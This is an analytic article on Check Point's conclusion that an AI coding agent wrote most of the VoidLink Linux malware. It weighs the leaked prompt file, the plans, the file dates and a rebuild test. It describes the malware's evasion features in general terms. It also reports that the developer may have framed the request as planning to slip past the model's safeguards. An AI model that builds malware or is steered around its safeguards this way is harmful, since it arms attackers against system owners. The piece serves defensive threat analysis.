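# The evidence that VoidLink malware was written mostly by an AI agent

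## What VoidLink is and how Check Point came to examine its origin

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux computers, a set of malicious programs and tools that work together, with a control panel and add-on modules. The security company Check Point found it in December 2025. In *VoidLink* (2026), a report dated 20 January, Check Point Research concluded that artificial intelligence had written the framework almost entirely, probably under the direction of one person, and that a first working version had taken less than a week. The team called it the first documented case of truly advanced malware written this way.

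Security researchers rarely learn how malware was made, because they usually have only the finished program. In this case, the developer's mistakes also exposed plans, source code and test records. These files led Check Point to reverse its view of VoidLink, which it had publicly described one week before as the work of several skilled developers.

### What the malware does

*Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), Check Point Research's first report on the malware, gives the fullest general description of it. Intruders would use VoidLink after gaining access to a machine. The researchers judged from its design that it is meant to stay there unnoticed for a long time, monitor activity and collect data.

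VoidLink's implant, the part that runs on the victim's machine, is written in Zig, a language that malware authors rarely use. It receives commands from a command-and-control server, the attacker's machine, and sends stolen data back to it. The operator uses a Chinese-language web dashboard with pages for managing infected machines, the stages of an attack and the supporting infrastructure. On one page, the operator can build new implants, choosing their features and how cautiously they behave.

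Check Point counted 37 plugins, the add-on modules that an operator can send to an implant. Some gather passwords and keys, some map the surrounding network or spread to other machines, and others erase traces from logs. The set was not quite finished, since it included a test plugin that does nothing and another that the researchers judged would not work.

VoidLink also carries several rootkits, software that hides an intruder's files, processes or connections from the machine's owner. The implant picks one to suit the infected machine's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It also looks for security products, calculates a risk score for the machine and acts more slowly where the risk of discovery is high. If it detects tampering, it deletes itself.

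Much of VoidLink's design concerns cloud computing, where companies rent machines from a provider instead of owning them. The implant can detect which of five providers runs the machine (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent), and the researchers found plans to add three more. It can also detect whether it is inside Docker or Kubernetes, which run programs in isolated compartments called containers. It collects login details for cloud accounts and for Git, which programmers use to store code. Check Point therefore thought software engineers might be a target, either for espionage or for a later supply-chain attack, in which intruders tamper with a product before it reaches its users.

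### The first assessment

Check Point had started with a small cluster of Linux samples it had not seen before. Many still contained debugging information and other leftovers from development, and the differences between them suggested that the work was quick and ongoing. The team thought they were unfinished builds of a tool not yet in wide use. On 13 January, Check Point reported that it knew of no real-world infections.

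In the report, Check Point referred to VoidLink's makers in the plural, as "Chinese-affiliated developers" whose exact affiliation was unclear. They had a strong command of Go, Zig, C and modern web frameworks such as React, and detailed knowledge of operating system internals. Check Point inferred from the overall design and thorough documentation that VoidLink probably had a commercial purpose, but left open whether the customers would be legitimate security testers, criminals or a single client. The report contains nothing about AI.

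Check Point's later accounts make this first view sound firmer than it was in the published text. In its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), Check Point Research recalled that it had initially assessed VoidLink as the work of a coordinated group working intensively for months. CTech's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun* quotes the company as saying it had at first believed "a well-resourced organization" was responsible, perhaps one engaged in espionage. The researchers may well have thought so privately, but their report of 13 January gives no team size or development time. The judgement they reversed a week later was therefore a fairly loose one about "developers".

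### Planning files that did not fit

While continuing to track the malware and the servers behind it, the team found several lapses in the developer's own security. One was an open directory, a folder on a web server that anyone can browse. Together, the lapses exposed much of VoidLink's source code and internal documents, including detailed plans for three development teams. The plans covered more than 30 weeks, divided into sprints, which are short, planned blocks of work that each end with software that runs.

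The plans scheduled more than half a year of work for three teams. At face value, this supported the first assessment and suggested an even larger operation with money to spend. But Check Point had been watching VoidLink gain new functions almost in real time, and it was growing far faster than the schedule allowed. Teams sometimes finish early, but seldom by months.

The researchers went back to the documents and found clear signs that an AI model had generated the development plan. They now thought it likely that an AI had then built and tested the framework using that plan as its instructions. If so, the three teams and the 30 weeks were part of a model's output and don't show how many people worked on VoidLink or for how long.

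Documentation thus changed sides. On 13 January its thoroughness had counted towards a commercial product, and on 20 January the team treated thorough, evenly formatted documents as a mark of a language model. Both readings are reasonable on their own. What decided between them was the speed of development, which Check Point had observed independently of anything in the files. (The week separates two publications. Check Point did not say on what day it found the leaked material.)

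### How an AI coding agent works from a plan

An AI coding agent is a language model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human typing. Check Point named the agent as TRAE SOLO. TRAE was at the time an application for writing, running and testing code, made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes two modes. In the ordinary mode, TRAE works much like any modern code editor and suggests ways to complete and tidy code. In SOLO mode, the developer states a goal in plain language, hands over whole phases of the work and supervises the result. TRAE's site advertises that SOLO can operate the browser, terminal and editor.

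SOLO was TRAE's paid tier. According to Amplifying's *Trae / Trae Agent*, ByteDance announced on 24 August 2026 that it would merge TRAE into its Doubao platform, so the product the VoidLink developer used is being phased out under that name.

TRAE automatically creates helper files that preserve parts of the developer's guidance to the model. Copies of these files appear to have been transferred to the developer's server along with VoidLink's source code, and the open directory exposed them.

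Check Point described the working method as spec-driven development. The developer specifies what the software should be, makes a plan, breaks it into tasks, and only then lets an agent carry them out one by one. According to Check Point Research's reconstruction, the AI also wrote the plan for VoidLink, leaving the human to set the goals and limits at the start, test the results and refine the specifications between sprints. Sprints suit this arrangement because each one ends with working code that the developer can save and return to if the agent later breaks something.

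Ordinary software developers also moved towards this method during 2025, as Check Point Research noted, with tools such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and TRAE. The method matters to an investigator because it leaves written records. An agent of this kind works from instructions in plain text files, which stay in the project beside the code. Somebody who asks a chatbot for one function at a time and pastes in the answers leaves much less behind. Leftover plans, test reports, logs and source files are all called development artifacts.

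### The publications, January to March 2026

Other research teams were examining VoidLink in the same period, with different material in hand.

- 13 January: Check Point published its first report.
- 16 January: the cloud security company Sysdig published an examination of the malware's code. In Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), the company's researchers put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%.
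- 20 January: Check Point published its conclusion that AI had written almost all of VoidLink. In an accompanying blog post for general readers, Check Point added that nobody had used the malware against victims.
- 9 February: the security provider Ontinue published an analysis of the implant, a date that comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*. Its researcher Rhys Downing, in *VoidLink*, reported strong signs of an AI coding agent.
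- 10 February: Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns*, described a group that was already using the malware. They work for Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, which knew of victims from September 2025 to January 2026.
- March: the research team of the software company Elastic published Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*. It had obtained a separate collection of rootkit source code, and found in it further support for AI-driven development.
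- 29 March: Check Point returned to the case in its digest of AI use in cybercrime.

The order of these dates affects how much weight each publication deserves. The Hacker News (2026) credits Sysdig with first pointing out that a language model might have written part of VoidLink. Sysdig published its estimate four days before Check Point disclosed the leaked files, so the disclosure cannot have influenced it. The Talos and Elastic researchers both refer to Check Point's findings, so they knew Check Point's conclusion when they wrote, although Elastic's team also had source code of its own to check it against.

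In its March digest, Check Point wrote that the AI involvement had been "invisible" until the developer's security failure exposed it. That fits Check Point's own experience well enough, but Sysdig's researchers had already thought AI assistance more likely than not.

Sysdig, however, thought the most likely explanation was that a skilled Chinese-speaking developer supplied the architecture and security expertise and used AI to speed up routine parts of the code. Check Point concluded that AI did a much larger share of the work, so the companies' agreement that a model helped supports Check Point's conclusion less than it may seem to.

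### The claims inside the conclusion

Check Point's conclusion combines five claims, and the evidence for one of them may do little for another.

- An AI wrote the plans. This concerns the documents alone. A programmer can ask a model for a development plan and then write every line of the software by hand.
- The code follows the plans. A close match between the two is what one would expect if somebody built the software from the documents. It would also appear if somebody had a model write up code that already existed, so the order in which they came into being matters.
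- An AI wrote most of the code. Human programmers follow written standards too, and a match with the plans cannot by itself settle who or what produced the code.
- One person directed the work. If the three teams existed only in an AI-generated plan, they are no evidence of a large group. But several people can share an agent, or take turns with it, and heavy use of AI does not rule that out.
- It took under a week. Here the period runs from the start of the project to the first functional implant, and leaves out later work on the wider framework. The claim depends on when the project really began, including whether any earlier version of VoidLink existed.

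## The leaked instruction file, plans and source code

The claims about VoidLink's plans and code rest mainly on the leak, which contained a short instruction file that TRAE had generated, a large set of planning documents and much of the source code. The instruction file is the strongest evidence that the developer used AI, but it covers only the start of the project. The plans and code cover far more of the work but are weaker evidence of whether the developer or the AI did it.

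### How the files came to light

Check Point Research was cautious about how TRAE's helper files reached the server with the open directory. SC Media quotes Eli Smadja, the research group's manager, as saying that they "appear to have been copied alongside the source code."

Such a mistake is easy to make when an agent's files are in the same folder as the program. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that agents leave in projects on GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site. The marker for TRAE is a folder called ".trae", which had about 4,400 matches on GitHub on 20 October 2025. The equivalent folder for Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had about 141,000.

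Linux and macOS leave folders whose names begin with a dot out of ordinary file listings, so someone who copies a whole project to a server can include an agent's hidden folder without noticing. The TRAE files could plausibly have leaked this way, but Check Point did not report where in the project they were.

*Agentic Much?* (2026), another study of coding agents on GitHub, points out that developers can also switch such traces off. A project without traces may still be an agent's work, so their absence proves little and is much less informative than their presence.

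Check Point did not discuss whether somebody could have planted the files to mislead investigators. Such a deception seems unlikely, because whoever planted them would have had to give away much of the source code of a working malware framework to be convincing.

### The seven parts of the instruction file

The instruction file is in Chinese and has seven parts, each with a heading. Check Point Research published the headings with a translation and a short description of each part, so the outline below follows those descriptions.

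- **Objective.** The first task is to plan. Programming comes later.
- **Material acquisition.** The model is to consult an existing text file whose name means "C2 architecture", C2 being short for command and control. Check Point thought this file probably contained the first design ideas for the platform.
- **Architecture breakdown.** Here the model has to divide the design into the separate components that a working framework would need.
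- **Risk and compliance.** This part deals with the legal limits of the work.
- **Code repository mapping.** The heading refers to code that already existed. Check Point took it as a sign that the developer had given the model a small codebase to start from.
- **Deliverables.** The developer wanted a summary of the architecture, an overview of risk and compliance, and a technical roadmap for turning the concept into a working platform.
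- **Next steps.** The model confirms that it will extract the relevant information once it receives the text file.

Check Point thought the developer might have framed the file this way to get past the model's safeguards, but could not tell whether that was the reason or whether the developer found it more efficient to plan first. Either motive fits the same division of work between the developer and the model.

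The instruction file is strong evidence of authorship because its content is so specific. Robbes and colleagues note that an agent's configuration file shows only that somebody set the agent up at least once in a project. A programmer might install TRAE, try it for an hour and go back to writing by hand, and the folder would still be there. VoidLink's instruction file also records somebody giving the model a design for a command-and-control platform and asking for a plan to build it, and Check Point found the file on the same server as the code for such a platform.

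All seven parts cover preparation, and none records the malware being built. At the end of the last part, the model has still not received the text file.

### What kind of file it is

The last part is a reply from the model, which is a little odd in a list of instructions. The model therefore wrote at least some of the text, and all of it may be a tidied version of a request that the developer had phrased more loosely. Check Point Research called the file an "instruction document" and then a "prompt document", and described its contents as a summary of the developer's first exchange with the agent.

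TRAE's own publications describe several features that could have produced something like it. According to TRAE's changelog, SOLO mode organises a user's requirements into an editable document, and a later update added editable documents for the technical architecture. TRAE can also optimise the wording of a prompt before the model acts on it, and one update reduced how often this feature mixed Chinese with English. Users can also write standing rules for the AI, for all their projects or just one.

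TRAE's *Tool Panels*, a help page that survives as an apparent copy on another site, describes how users work with the requirements and architecture documents. The documents appear as drafts in a viewing panel and support Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. Users can edit a draft by hand or select a passage for the AI to revise.

None of these descriptions quite matches Check Point's account of an automatic helper file. The changelog also does not specify where the generated documents are saved. *TRAE Work*, a guide by Dai published by the software company Verdent, gives file names for a later TRAE product. That product's planning feature writes a specification, a task list and a checklist into a subfolder of ".trae", then waits for the user's approval before it starts work. Check Point did not publish the name of VoidLink's instruction file, so it is hard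 to match the file to any particular feature.

The uncertainty does little to weaken the main inference, because any of these features would tie TRAE to the project. It is a stronger reason for caution about inferring the developer's intentions from the headings and phrasing, which the model may have produced.

### The design file and the starting code

TRAE started with the developer's design file and some code, which Check Point Research called a "thin skeleton" and an "existing minimal codebase". The researchers think this code was later rewritten from end to end.

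Both items fit how the tool works. TRAE's changelog lists text files among the material users can attach to a conversation. In the introductory post *SOLO is All You Need*, Shen told prospective users that SOLO could work directly in an existing codebase and would follow its conventions.

The starting material's contribution is harder to establish. Check Point said that the text file "likely contained" the first design and that the instruction file "suggests" a starting codebase. The researchers therefore appear to have inferred both from the instruction file. They did not give the size of the early code or compare it with the finished framework, so only their statement supports the claim of a complete rewrite.

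If the skeleton was small and none of it remains, the statement that AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely" can stand for the code. It may not hold for the design. Much of VoidLink's sophistication lies in its architecture, such as the add-on modules, the choice of rootkit to suit each machine and the way it adapts to security products. A detailed design file could already have contained many of those ideas, which would fit Sysdig's view that a skilled developer supplied the architecture.

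The file name is not enough to determine what the design file contained, or where it or the skeleton came from. The file could just as well have been a page of rough notes. It could also have come from an earlier session with a different model, and the skeleton could have come from someone else's open-source tool.

### The planning documents

The planning material is much larger. Check Point Research found Markdown files in Chinese, sorted into eleven folders.

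| Folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| Development plans | Sprint schedules, task lists, progress tracking |
| Design documents | Architecture, module design, protocol specifications |
| Standards | Coding standards, interface specifications, best practices |
| Technical solutions | Approaches to implementation, detailed technical explanations |
| Technical research | Research on a Linux kernel technology, network analysis, designs for experiments |
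| Analysis reports | Assessments of the architecture, comparisons of functions |
| Progress reports | Weekly updates and updates at milestones |
| Deployment guides | Instructions for a quick start and for full installation |
| Problem analysis | Bug reports, lists of issues, summaries of fixes |
| Test reports | Results of tests and validation |
| Protocols | A register of command codes, message formats |

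Some of these documents, such as the designs, standards and sprint schedules, would normally exist before any code does. Others, such as the bug-fix summaries and test results, only make sense once there is code to fix and test. The collection therefore looks like the working papers of a project already under way.

Check Point's researchers thought that some of the documents were the direct output of the planning request in the instruction file, so others may have had a different origin. The agent could have written the later reports as it worked, since Shen promised in the post that SOLO would give "a clear summary of what has been built" after each job. The developer could also have written some of them.

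The earliest plan covers 20 weeks and divides the work among three teams. The Core Team was to write in Zig, the Arsenal Team in C and the Backend Team in Go. Elsewhere, Check Point gave a schedule of more than 30 weeks. It did not explain the difference, but the plan may have grown during the project. The plan refers to companion files with the details of each sprint and includes files with coding rules for everyone.

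The division into teams partly follows the structure of the malware. VoidLink's implant is written in Zig, and the rootkit source code that Elastic Security Labs obtained separately is in C. A single developer could usefully split the work the same way and call each part a "team".

In TRAE, "team" can also mean a group of AI agents. TRAE's *SOLO Coder*, a help page from the same unofficial copy, describes how users can combine several agents into "your own AI team" and lists ready-made roles such as backend architect and performance expert. Check Point did not report that VoidLink's teams corresponded to separate agents. Researchers at Cisco Talos thought the development seemed to be split into teams, but the plans cannot show whether any of those teams had human members.

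### Whether a language model wrote the plans

The features that Check Point Research took as marks of a language model were tight structure, consistent formatting and exceptional detail.

These features alone are weak evidence, because people at large companies write documents like these too, often from templates that make every page look alike. Check Point did not report comparing the plans with human-written ones or estimating how often its researchers would confuse the two. Readers who want to judge the style themselves have only a few published pictures.

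The documents also contained acceptance criteria, the conditions that a piece of work must meet before it counts as finished. These suit an AI agent, which, as Robbes and colleagues explain, runs in a loop. A program sends the task to the language model, runs the tool the model requests, such as a compiler or a test, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model judges that the task is complete, and precise criteria help it judge correctly. But human teams write acceptance criteria for much the same reason, and did so long before coding agents existed.

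The link with the instruction file is more persuasive. In that file, the developer asked the model for an architecture summary and a technical roadmap, and the folders on the same server contain architecture documents and a detailed roadmap. TRAE is also designed to produce such material. Its changelog describes one of SOLO's agents as moving from a requirements document to tasks, then to code, a preview and a release. TRAE is therefore the obvious source of the plans.

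If the developer worked alone, the timetable for three teams also suggests AI authorship, because a person has little reason to spend days typing one out for imaginary teams, whereas a model can produce it in minutes. A real organisation with three teams would have every reason to write such a timetable. Because the argument assumes a single developer, using it to prove that there was only one would be circular.

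In *VoidLink: Sophisticated Linux Malware Built by AI*, a summary dated 25 February, the threat research team of the security company S2W (2026) wrote that the developer had led the planning and the writing of specifications, while AI had written most of the code. Check Point, by contrast, wrote that the model had generated the plan.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. SOLO Coder has a planning mode in which the agent drafts a plan from the user's request. The user can edit the draft by hand or ask the agent to change it, and the agent starts work only after the user confirms the plan. A developer who supplied the original design, corrected the drafts and approved the result could fairly claim to have led the planning, even if the model had written nearly every sentence.

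S2W's public summary contains no evidence for its version, and the full report is available only on request or by subscription. Check Point showed that the developer had asked the model for a roadmap, so its account of who wrote the text of the plans is better supported. It is still unclear whose ideas the plans contain, and the missing design file would be the best evidence of that.

### The match between the standards and the code

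VoidLink's plans included coding standards, which are rules about how to write a program, such as how to name things, how to arrange files and what to put in the comment at the top of each one. Check Point Research compared these standards with the source code it had recovered. It wrote that the conventions, structure and implementation patterns matched so closely that there was "little room for doubt" that the code had been written to those exact instructions.

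Check Point's published example is a pair of images showing the prescribed file header beside a header from the actual source code. Headers are easy to compare, but a header rule is also one of the easiest to follow, since a programmer can paste the same block into every file. A match in structure and patterns would be stronger evidence, but Check Point published no figures for that broader claim. It gave no count of the files that complied and no measure of how closely other projects follow their own rules.

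Even so, the code was very probably written to follow the standards. If the dates on the files are right, the earliest plan already included the standards files when the developer had only a small codebase, so a model is unlikely to have written the standards from finished code. It might more plausibly have taken some of the rules from the starting code, since SOLO tends to follow existing conventions, but the rest of the program would still have followed those rules.

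The match is much weaker evidence of who typed the code, since human programmers follow standards too, and Go and Zig both come with tools that put code into a standard layout automatically. Consistency over a very large program might count against a human author, because people tire of writing full headers and comments and begin to take shortcuts. That argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how disciplined the programmers were.

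A standard way to weigh such evidence is to compare how probable it would be under each explanation. If E is the evidence, the ratio is

P(E | an AI wrote the code) ÷ P(E | a person wrote the code).

A ratio far above one favours AI authorship, and a ratio near one changes little. The code would be fairly likely to match the standards whether an AI or a person wrote it, so the ratio for that match is modest. The ratio for the instruction file is much higher if the question is whether the developer used TRAE at all. A TRAE-generated file containing a request to plan a command-and-control platform would hardly ever appear beside the code for such a platform if nobody had used TRAE on it.

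The documents are strong evidence that TRAE made the plan, but they do not alone rule out that people wrote the code from it by hand. One person, or several, would have had to type a very large program in the time available, so the argument against hand coding depends largely on how fast VoidLink grew.

### The missing conversation

The most direct evidence would be the full record of the developer's conversation with the agent, which Check Point Research stated it did not have. Everything they exchanged after the opening guidance, through all the sprints, is missing.

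Such a record could largely settle who wrote the code. TRAE can display all the code changes from a conversation at the end of each round, and it has a change history panel. An investigator with that history could attribute particular lines to the agent and see how much the developer rewrote. The conversation would also show how often the agent made mistakes, and whether the developer solved the difficult problems or left them to the model.

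A version history of the source code might have been the next best evidence. Programmers save their work in steps called commits, each with a named author, and many agents add their own name to the commits they produce. Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million matches on GitHub for one email address that Claude Code uses for this purpose. For TRAE, the only marker they listed was the folder. Check Point did not describe any commit history from the VoidLink developer, and such a history might not have separated the agent's work from the human's.

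Because the record is missing, the model is also unidentified. TRAE is an application for using language models from various companies. When SOLO was introduced, it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to Shen. TRAE later added OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to its Max mode, the more powerful setting that SOLO Coder uses by default, and let users connect models of their choice. Check Point named the tool but not the model, so the "AI" in its conclusion could be any of these models, or more than one.

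### Who else has seen the files

Check Point Research presented the leaked material in tables and pictures. The pictures include a translated page of the development plan, the two file headers and part of a test report. The company does not appear to have released the files themselves, so outsiders cannot repeat its comparison of the standards with the code or look for documents that fit its account less well.

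There is good reason to withhold the files, because the source code is working malware that anyone could use if it were published. The plans are nearly as dangerous, since Check Point found that an AI agent could follow them to produce code resembling the original. The instruction file would be less risky to publish than either, and it is the most important of the three for establishing that the developer used AI.

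At the end of its report, Check Point thanked an outside researcher, known only by the handle @huairenWRLD, for collaborating. The researcher began investigating VoidLink after Check Point's first report of 13 January. Check Point did not say what the researcher found or whether they had seen the leaked files, so the credit cannot count as independent confirmation.

It is also unclear whether S2W had access to the plans. Its summary mentions development documents exposed by the developer's poor security and a planned schedule of 20 to 30 weeks, but both details were already in Check Point's report. S2W counted 35 plugins where Check Point had counted 37, which suggests that it examined some of VoidLink's components itself, but it could have done so without seeing the plans.

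The source code is better confirmed. Elastic Security Labs obtained a collection of rootkit source code, compiled programs and installation scripts. Elastic attributed it to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group because the code had Chinese comments and Alibaba's cloud servers were used. That link is fairly loose, since many Chinese-speaking programmers use Alibaba's servers, but the rootkits' functions also fit Check Point's description. Cisco Talos reported that the group it had seen using VoidLink had access to source code for the parts that run inside the kernel.

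Other people therefore had parts of VoidLink's source code, and researchers outside Check Point have examined some of it. So far, only Check Point has described the contents of the instruction file.

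## The file dates behind the claim of under a week

VoidLink's code appeared so quickly that an AI is a better explanation than human programmers, who could have followed its plans and coding standards just as well. Check Point Research worked out the speed mainly from two dates in the leaked files.

The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. A leaked test report from 4 December indicates that VoidLink was already working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. By then, somebody had uploaded a compiled version to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware and records when it receives them. Check Point's research began with that upload.

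### "Less than a week" and "a mere week"

27 November and 4 December are seven days apart. Check Point wrote in its January report that the developer had probably taken VoidLink from concept to working malware in "less than a week". Later in the report, it placed the test report "a mere week after the project began".

Both phrases can be right. Without times of day, the two dates could be anywhere from just over six to nearly eight days apart. The implant may also have first run a day or two before the test report. In its March digest, Check Point Research used both versions again, writing that the work was done "in under a week" and that the first functional implant appeared "around December 4", one week after the start. Check Point was a little more cautious in its blog post for general readers, writing that evidence "suggests" a functional stage in less than a week.

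The published dates allow no estimate more precise than "about a week." Writing 88,000 lines would mean roughly 14,700 a day over six days or 11,000 a day over eight, a difference that hardly affects the argument.

### Why the pace points to an AI

Over seven days, the average is about 12,600 lines a day. If a line has 30 characters, typing that much at 60 words a minute would take about 21 hours a day, leaving almost no time to think, test or sleep.

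A group sharing the work would have needed about 25 programmers, even if each finished 500 lines of working code a day, which would be very fast for low-level software like this. They would all have had to start at once, divide up a system that barely existed and write in one consistent style. An organisation able to do that is unlikely to have begun with a 20-week schedule.

The pace helps show whether people or an agent wrote the code, which the match between the code and the standards cannot do. People are extremely unlikely to type 88,000 lines in a week, and an agent is much more likely to produce that many, provided that it can work this fast. Check Point examined that separately by rebuilding part of VoidLink.

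A lot of code could also appear in a week if much of it already existed. The next table shows the pace under several assumptions, again allowing each programmer 500 lines a day.

| Assumption | New lines a day | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 88,000 lines are new and took seven days | 12,600 | About 25 |
| Half the lines existed on 27 November | 6,300 | About 13 |
| Only a quarter of the lines are new | 3,100 | About 6 |
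| All the lines are new, but work began on 1 October | 1,400 | About 3 |

The argument would still hold if the line count were far off. About 96% of the code would have had to exist already on 27 November for one fast programmer to have written the rest by hand. That is hard to reconcile with the small starting codebase that Check Point inferred. The match with the coding standards is also evidence against that much older code, which would have matched only if somebody had derived the rules from it.

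An error in the starting date would do more to weaken the case for AI authorship. If work began only eight weeks earlier, a small team working very hard could have written everything by hand.

Cisco Talos also argued from speed, but over a longer period. Its researchers cited a reported development time of "around two months", roughly the time between the earliest plan and Check Point's January reports, and thought that a small team would struggle to match it without an AI-enabled programming environment. Their judgement is useful because they study such frameworks for a living and did not rely on the one-week figure. But they took the two-month timeline from others' reports and did not measure the speed independently.

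### The first implant and the finished framework

Counted from 27 November, the 20-week plan would have ended in mid-April 2026, and the longer schedule of 30 weeks or more would have ended in late June at the earliest. Comparing these schedules with a single week makes the developer look 20 or 30 times faster than planned.

In March, Check Point Research wrote that what would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks took under a week. CTech had similarly reported in January that the AI planned a 30-week project for a human team, then did the work itself, completing the roughly 88,000 lines required in about a week.

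These versions claim more than the evidence supports. The plans covered the whole framework, but at the end of the week the developer had a first functional implant. According to Check Point's January account, the developer added components and set up command-and-control servers while the researchers were watching. Nothing in that account indicates that the finished product had 88,000 lines.

VoidLink was incomplete when Check Point Research first described it on 13 January. In the latest samples, most components seemed nearly complete, and the control server and dashboard worked. A feature for passing messages between infected machines, so that not all of them need internet access, was only partly built.

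By 13 January, 47 days had passed since the date on the earliest plan. The nearly finished framework had therefore taken about a third of the 20-week schedule, or a little under a quarter of the 30-week one. The true fractions are somewhat lower, because the samples were older than the report. Development was still fast, at three to five times the planned speed, but finishing in a week would have meant 20 or 30 times.

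Even that comparison depends on the schedules being realistic. If a model wrote them, they contain its estimate of how long three human teams would need, and an overestimate would make almost any developer look fast. Lines of code per day are a better basis for the argument because they don't depend on that estimate.

Check Point also saw the malware change rapidly from one sample to the next, which is evidence of fast development that did not come from the leaked files. It reported these changes before it said anything about AI, so it did not write the observation to fit the later conclusion.

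However, the samples mainly show what happened after the first build and can't confirm how long that build took. Check Point has not published a list of which functions appeared in each sample and when. The developer may also have finished some components earlier and added them one at a time, which would make the programming look faster than it was.

### What the 88,000 lines may include

The line count comes from the leaked project report, which Check Point Research published as an image with some translations added. Check Point had much of the source code but gave no count of its own. Given how the project worked, the agent probably wrote the report, in which case the figure is an AI's description of its own output. Coding agents can count lines reliably with ordinary tools, but they can also report results they have not checked.

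Check Point did not specify what the total covers. It could include third-party libraries, automatically generated files, tests, comments or the code the developer started with. Check Point's March digest describes all of it as "functional code", but in January the company had written only that VoidLink was functional and had reached that size.

A line count can depend heavily on which files are included. In the rootkit files that Elastic Security Labs obtained separately, three stand-alone rootkits have 1,148, 767 and 876 lines, or about 2,800 in total. The collection also contains ten successive versions of one small program for hiding network connections, so counting every version would count much of the same code repeatedly.

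Elastic also found three copies of a file called vmlinux.h, which lists the data structures of a Linux kernel. Programmers normally generate this file with a tool, and it often has more than 100,000 lines. One full copy would be larger than all of VoidLink as measured in the test report, so the count probably left out such files, unless the project did not yet contain any. This makes the figure slightly more credible, but it doesn't show whether the count included libraries or the starting code.

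Line counts are also an imperfect way to compare a model with a person. Models often write more comments and repeat more code than a programmer would, so a human team might have produced the same functions in far fewer lines. The earlier figure of 25 programmers estimates how many people it would take to write this particular code by hand. A smaller group could perhaps have built an equivalent implant, though probably not in a week.

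### How far the dates can be trusted

Check Point described the two documents as "timestamped" but did not say whether the dates were in the text or stored with the files by the operating system. A language model has no clock, so any date it writes comes from the software around it, the user or a guess.

Linux records when a file's contents last changed, but someone with control of the file can easily change that date. The developer evidently knew this, because Check Point's first report lists a VoidLink plugin that alters file dates on infected machines to confuse investigators.

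Deliberate forgery seems unlikely, because the developer apparently exposed the files by mistake and had no obvious reason to make the project look a week old. An accidental change is more plausible, since copying a file often gives the copy a new date. If the plan's date changed this way, 27 November is the day somebody copied it, and work could have started earlier. If the test report's date changed, the report is older than 4 December and the work went even faster than Check Point thought. One copying operation is unlikely to explain both dates, because it would normally have given both files the same date.

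The VirusTotal upload date is the only one that an outside party recorded. VirusTotal records the time on its own computers, so the uploader cannot backdate it. The date is therefore good evidence for the end of the period, since a compiled version must have existed by then. It doesn't show how many lines of source code went into that version or when anyone began writing them.

Check Point did not publish the exact day of the upload. Its first report lists the digital fingerprints of nine VoidLink files, which other researchers can use to look up when VirusTotal first received each one. Check Point did not say whether the earliest build is on the list.

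No comparable record exists for the start. Check Point wrote that development "likely began in late November 2025", and the earliest planning document it recovered is dated 27 November. Some work must have come before that document, including the developer's design file and presumably the instruction file, for which Check Point published no date.

Other leaked files, including weekly progress reports and lists of bug fixes, could help settle the matter, since Check Point wrote that many of the files had timestamps. If none of these reports and lists is older than late November, the short timetable becomes much more convincing. Bug fixes from October would seriously weaken it. So far, Check Point has released only the two dates.

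Cisco Talos knew of victims from September 2025. It thinks that the leaked documents show when the developer worked on version 2.0 and that the earlier activity involved version 1.0. If so, the project did not begin on 27 November, and the developer spent the week producing a new version. The argument from speed would then depend on how much of the old code the developer kept.

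## Check Point's test of rebuilding VoidLink with an AI agent

The argument from speed works only if an AI agent could have written a program like VoidLink in about a week. Check Point Research tested whether AI could write such a program at all by giving the leaked specifications to a model and comparing the resulting code with the original. The test makes AI authorship more plausible, but Check Point did not publish how long it took. Better evidence about speed comes from software companies whose agents wrote large, legitimate programs in 2026.

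### What the researchers did

The researchers used TRAE, as VoidLink's developer had, but in its ordinary mode rather than SOLO. SOLO was available only to paying users, and Check Point Research considered the ordinary mode sufficient because the plans already existed. The ordinary mode also has agents, including a built-in one called Builder that can write code and run commands, according to TRAE's changelog.

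The model implemented the specifications one sprint at a time, following the leaked coding rules and feature lists. Tests based on the acceptance criteria checked each feature. As it worked, the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's real source "in structure and content".

Check Point illustrated the test with pictures of the first sprint in progress, the source files after the second sprint and a log of completed work. It concluded that a developer could hand almost all the coding to a model in this way.

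Check Point published no comparison beyond the phrase "in structure and content." Some press coverage made a stronger claim. Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI* says the new code "closely matched" the real framework. Check Point Research did not mention the test when it restated its case in March.

### Details that Check Point did not report

Another team would need much more information to judge the result or repeat the test. Check Point did not report:

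- which model it used, although it acknowledged that the choice affects the quality and style of the code
- how many sprints the model completed (the pictures show only the first two, and the earliest plan covers 20 weeks)
- how long the work took. One paragraph has the model generating code "slowly", and the next has it working "quickly"
- how the researchers judged resemblance, or how much of the code they compared
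- how often they had to step in and correct the model
- whether the rebuilt program worked as a whole
- how closely human programmers, or a model with different specifications, would have matched the original.

If the model stopped after two sprints, the test covered a small part of VoidLink, and perhaps an easier one. Early sprints usually lay the groundwork for a program, and the more difficult parts, such as the rootkits, may have come later in the plan.

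Code can also compile and look clean without working. In *Disposable Tooling*, Adam Chester (2026) of SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks to test its clients' defences, described a first attempt at an AI-generated tool that failed this way. Check Point's tests of individual features make such a complete failure less likely, but passing them would not show that the parts worked together.

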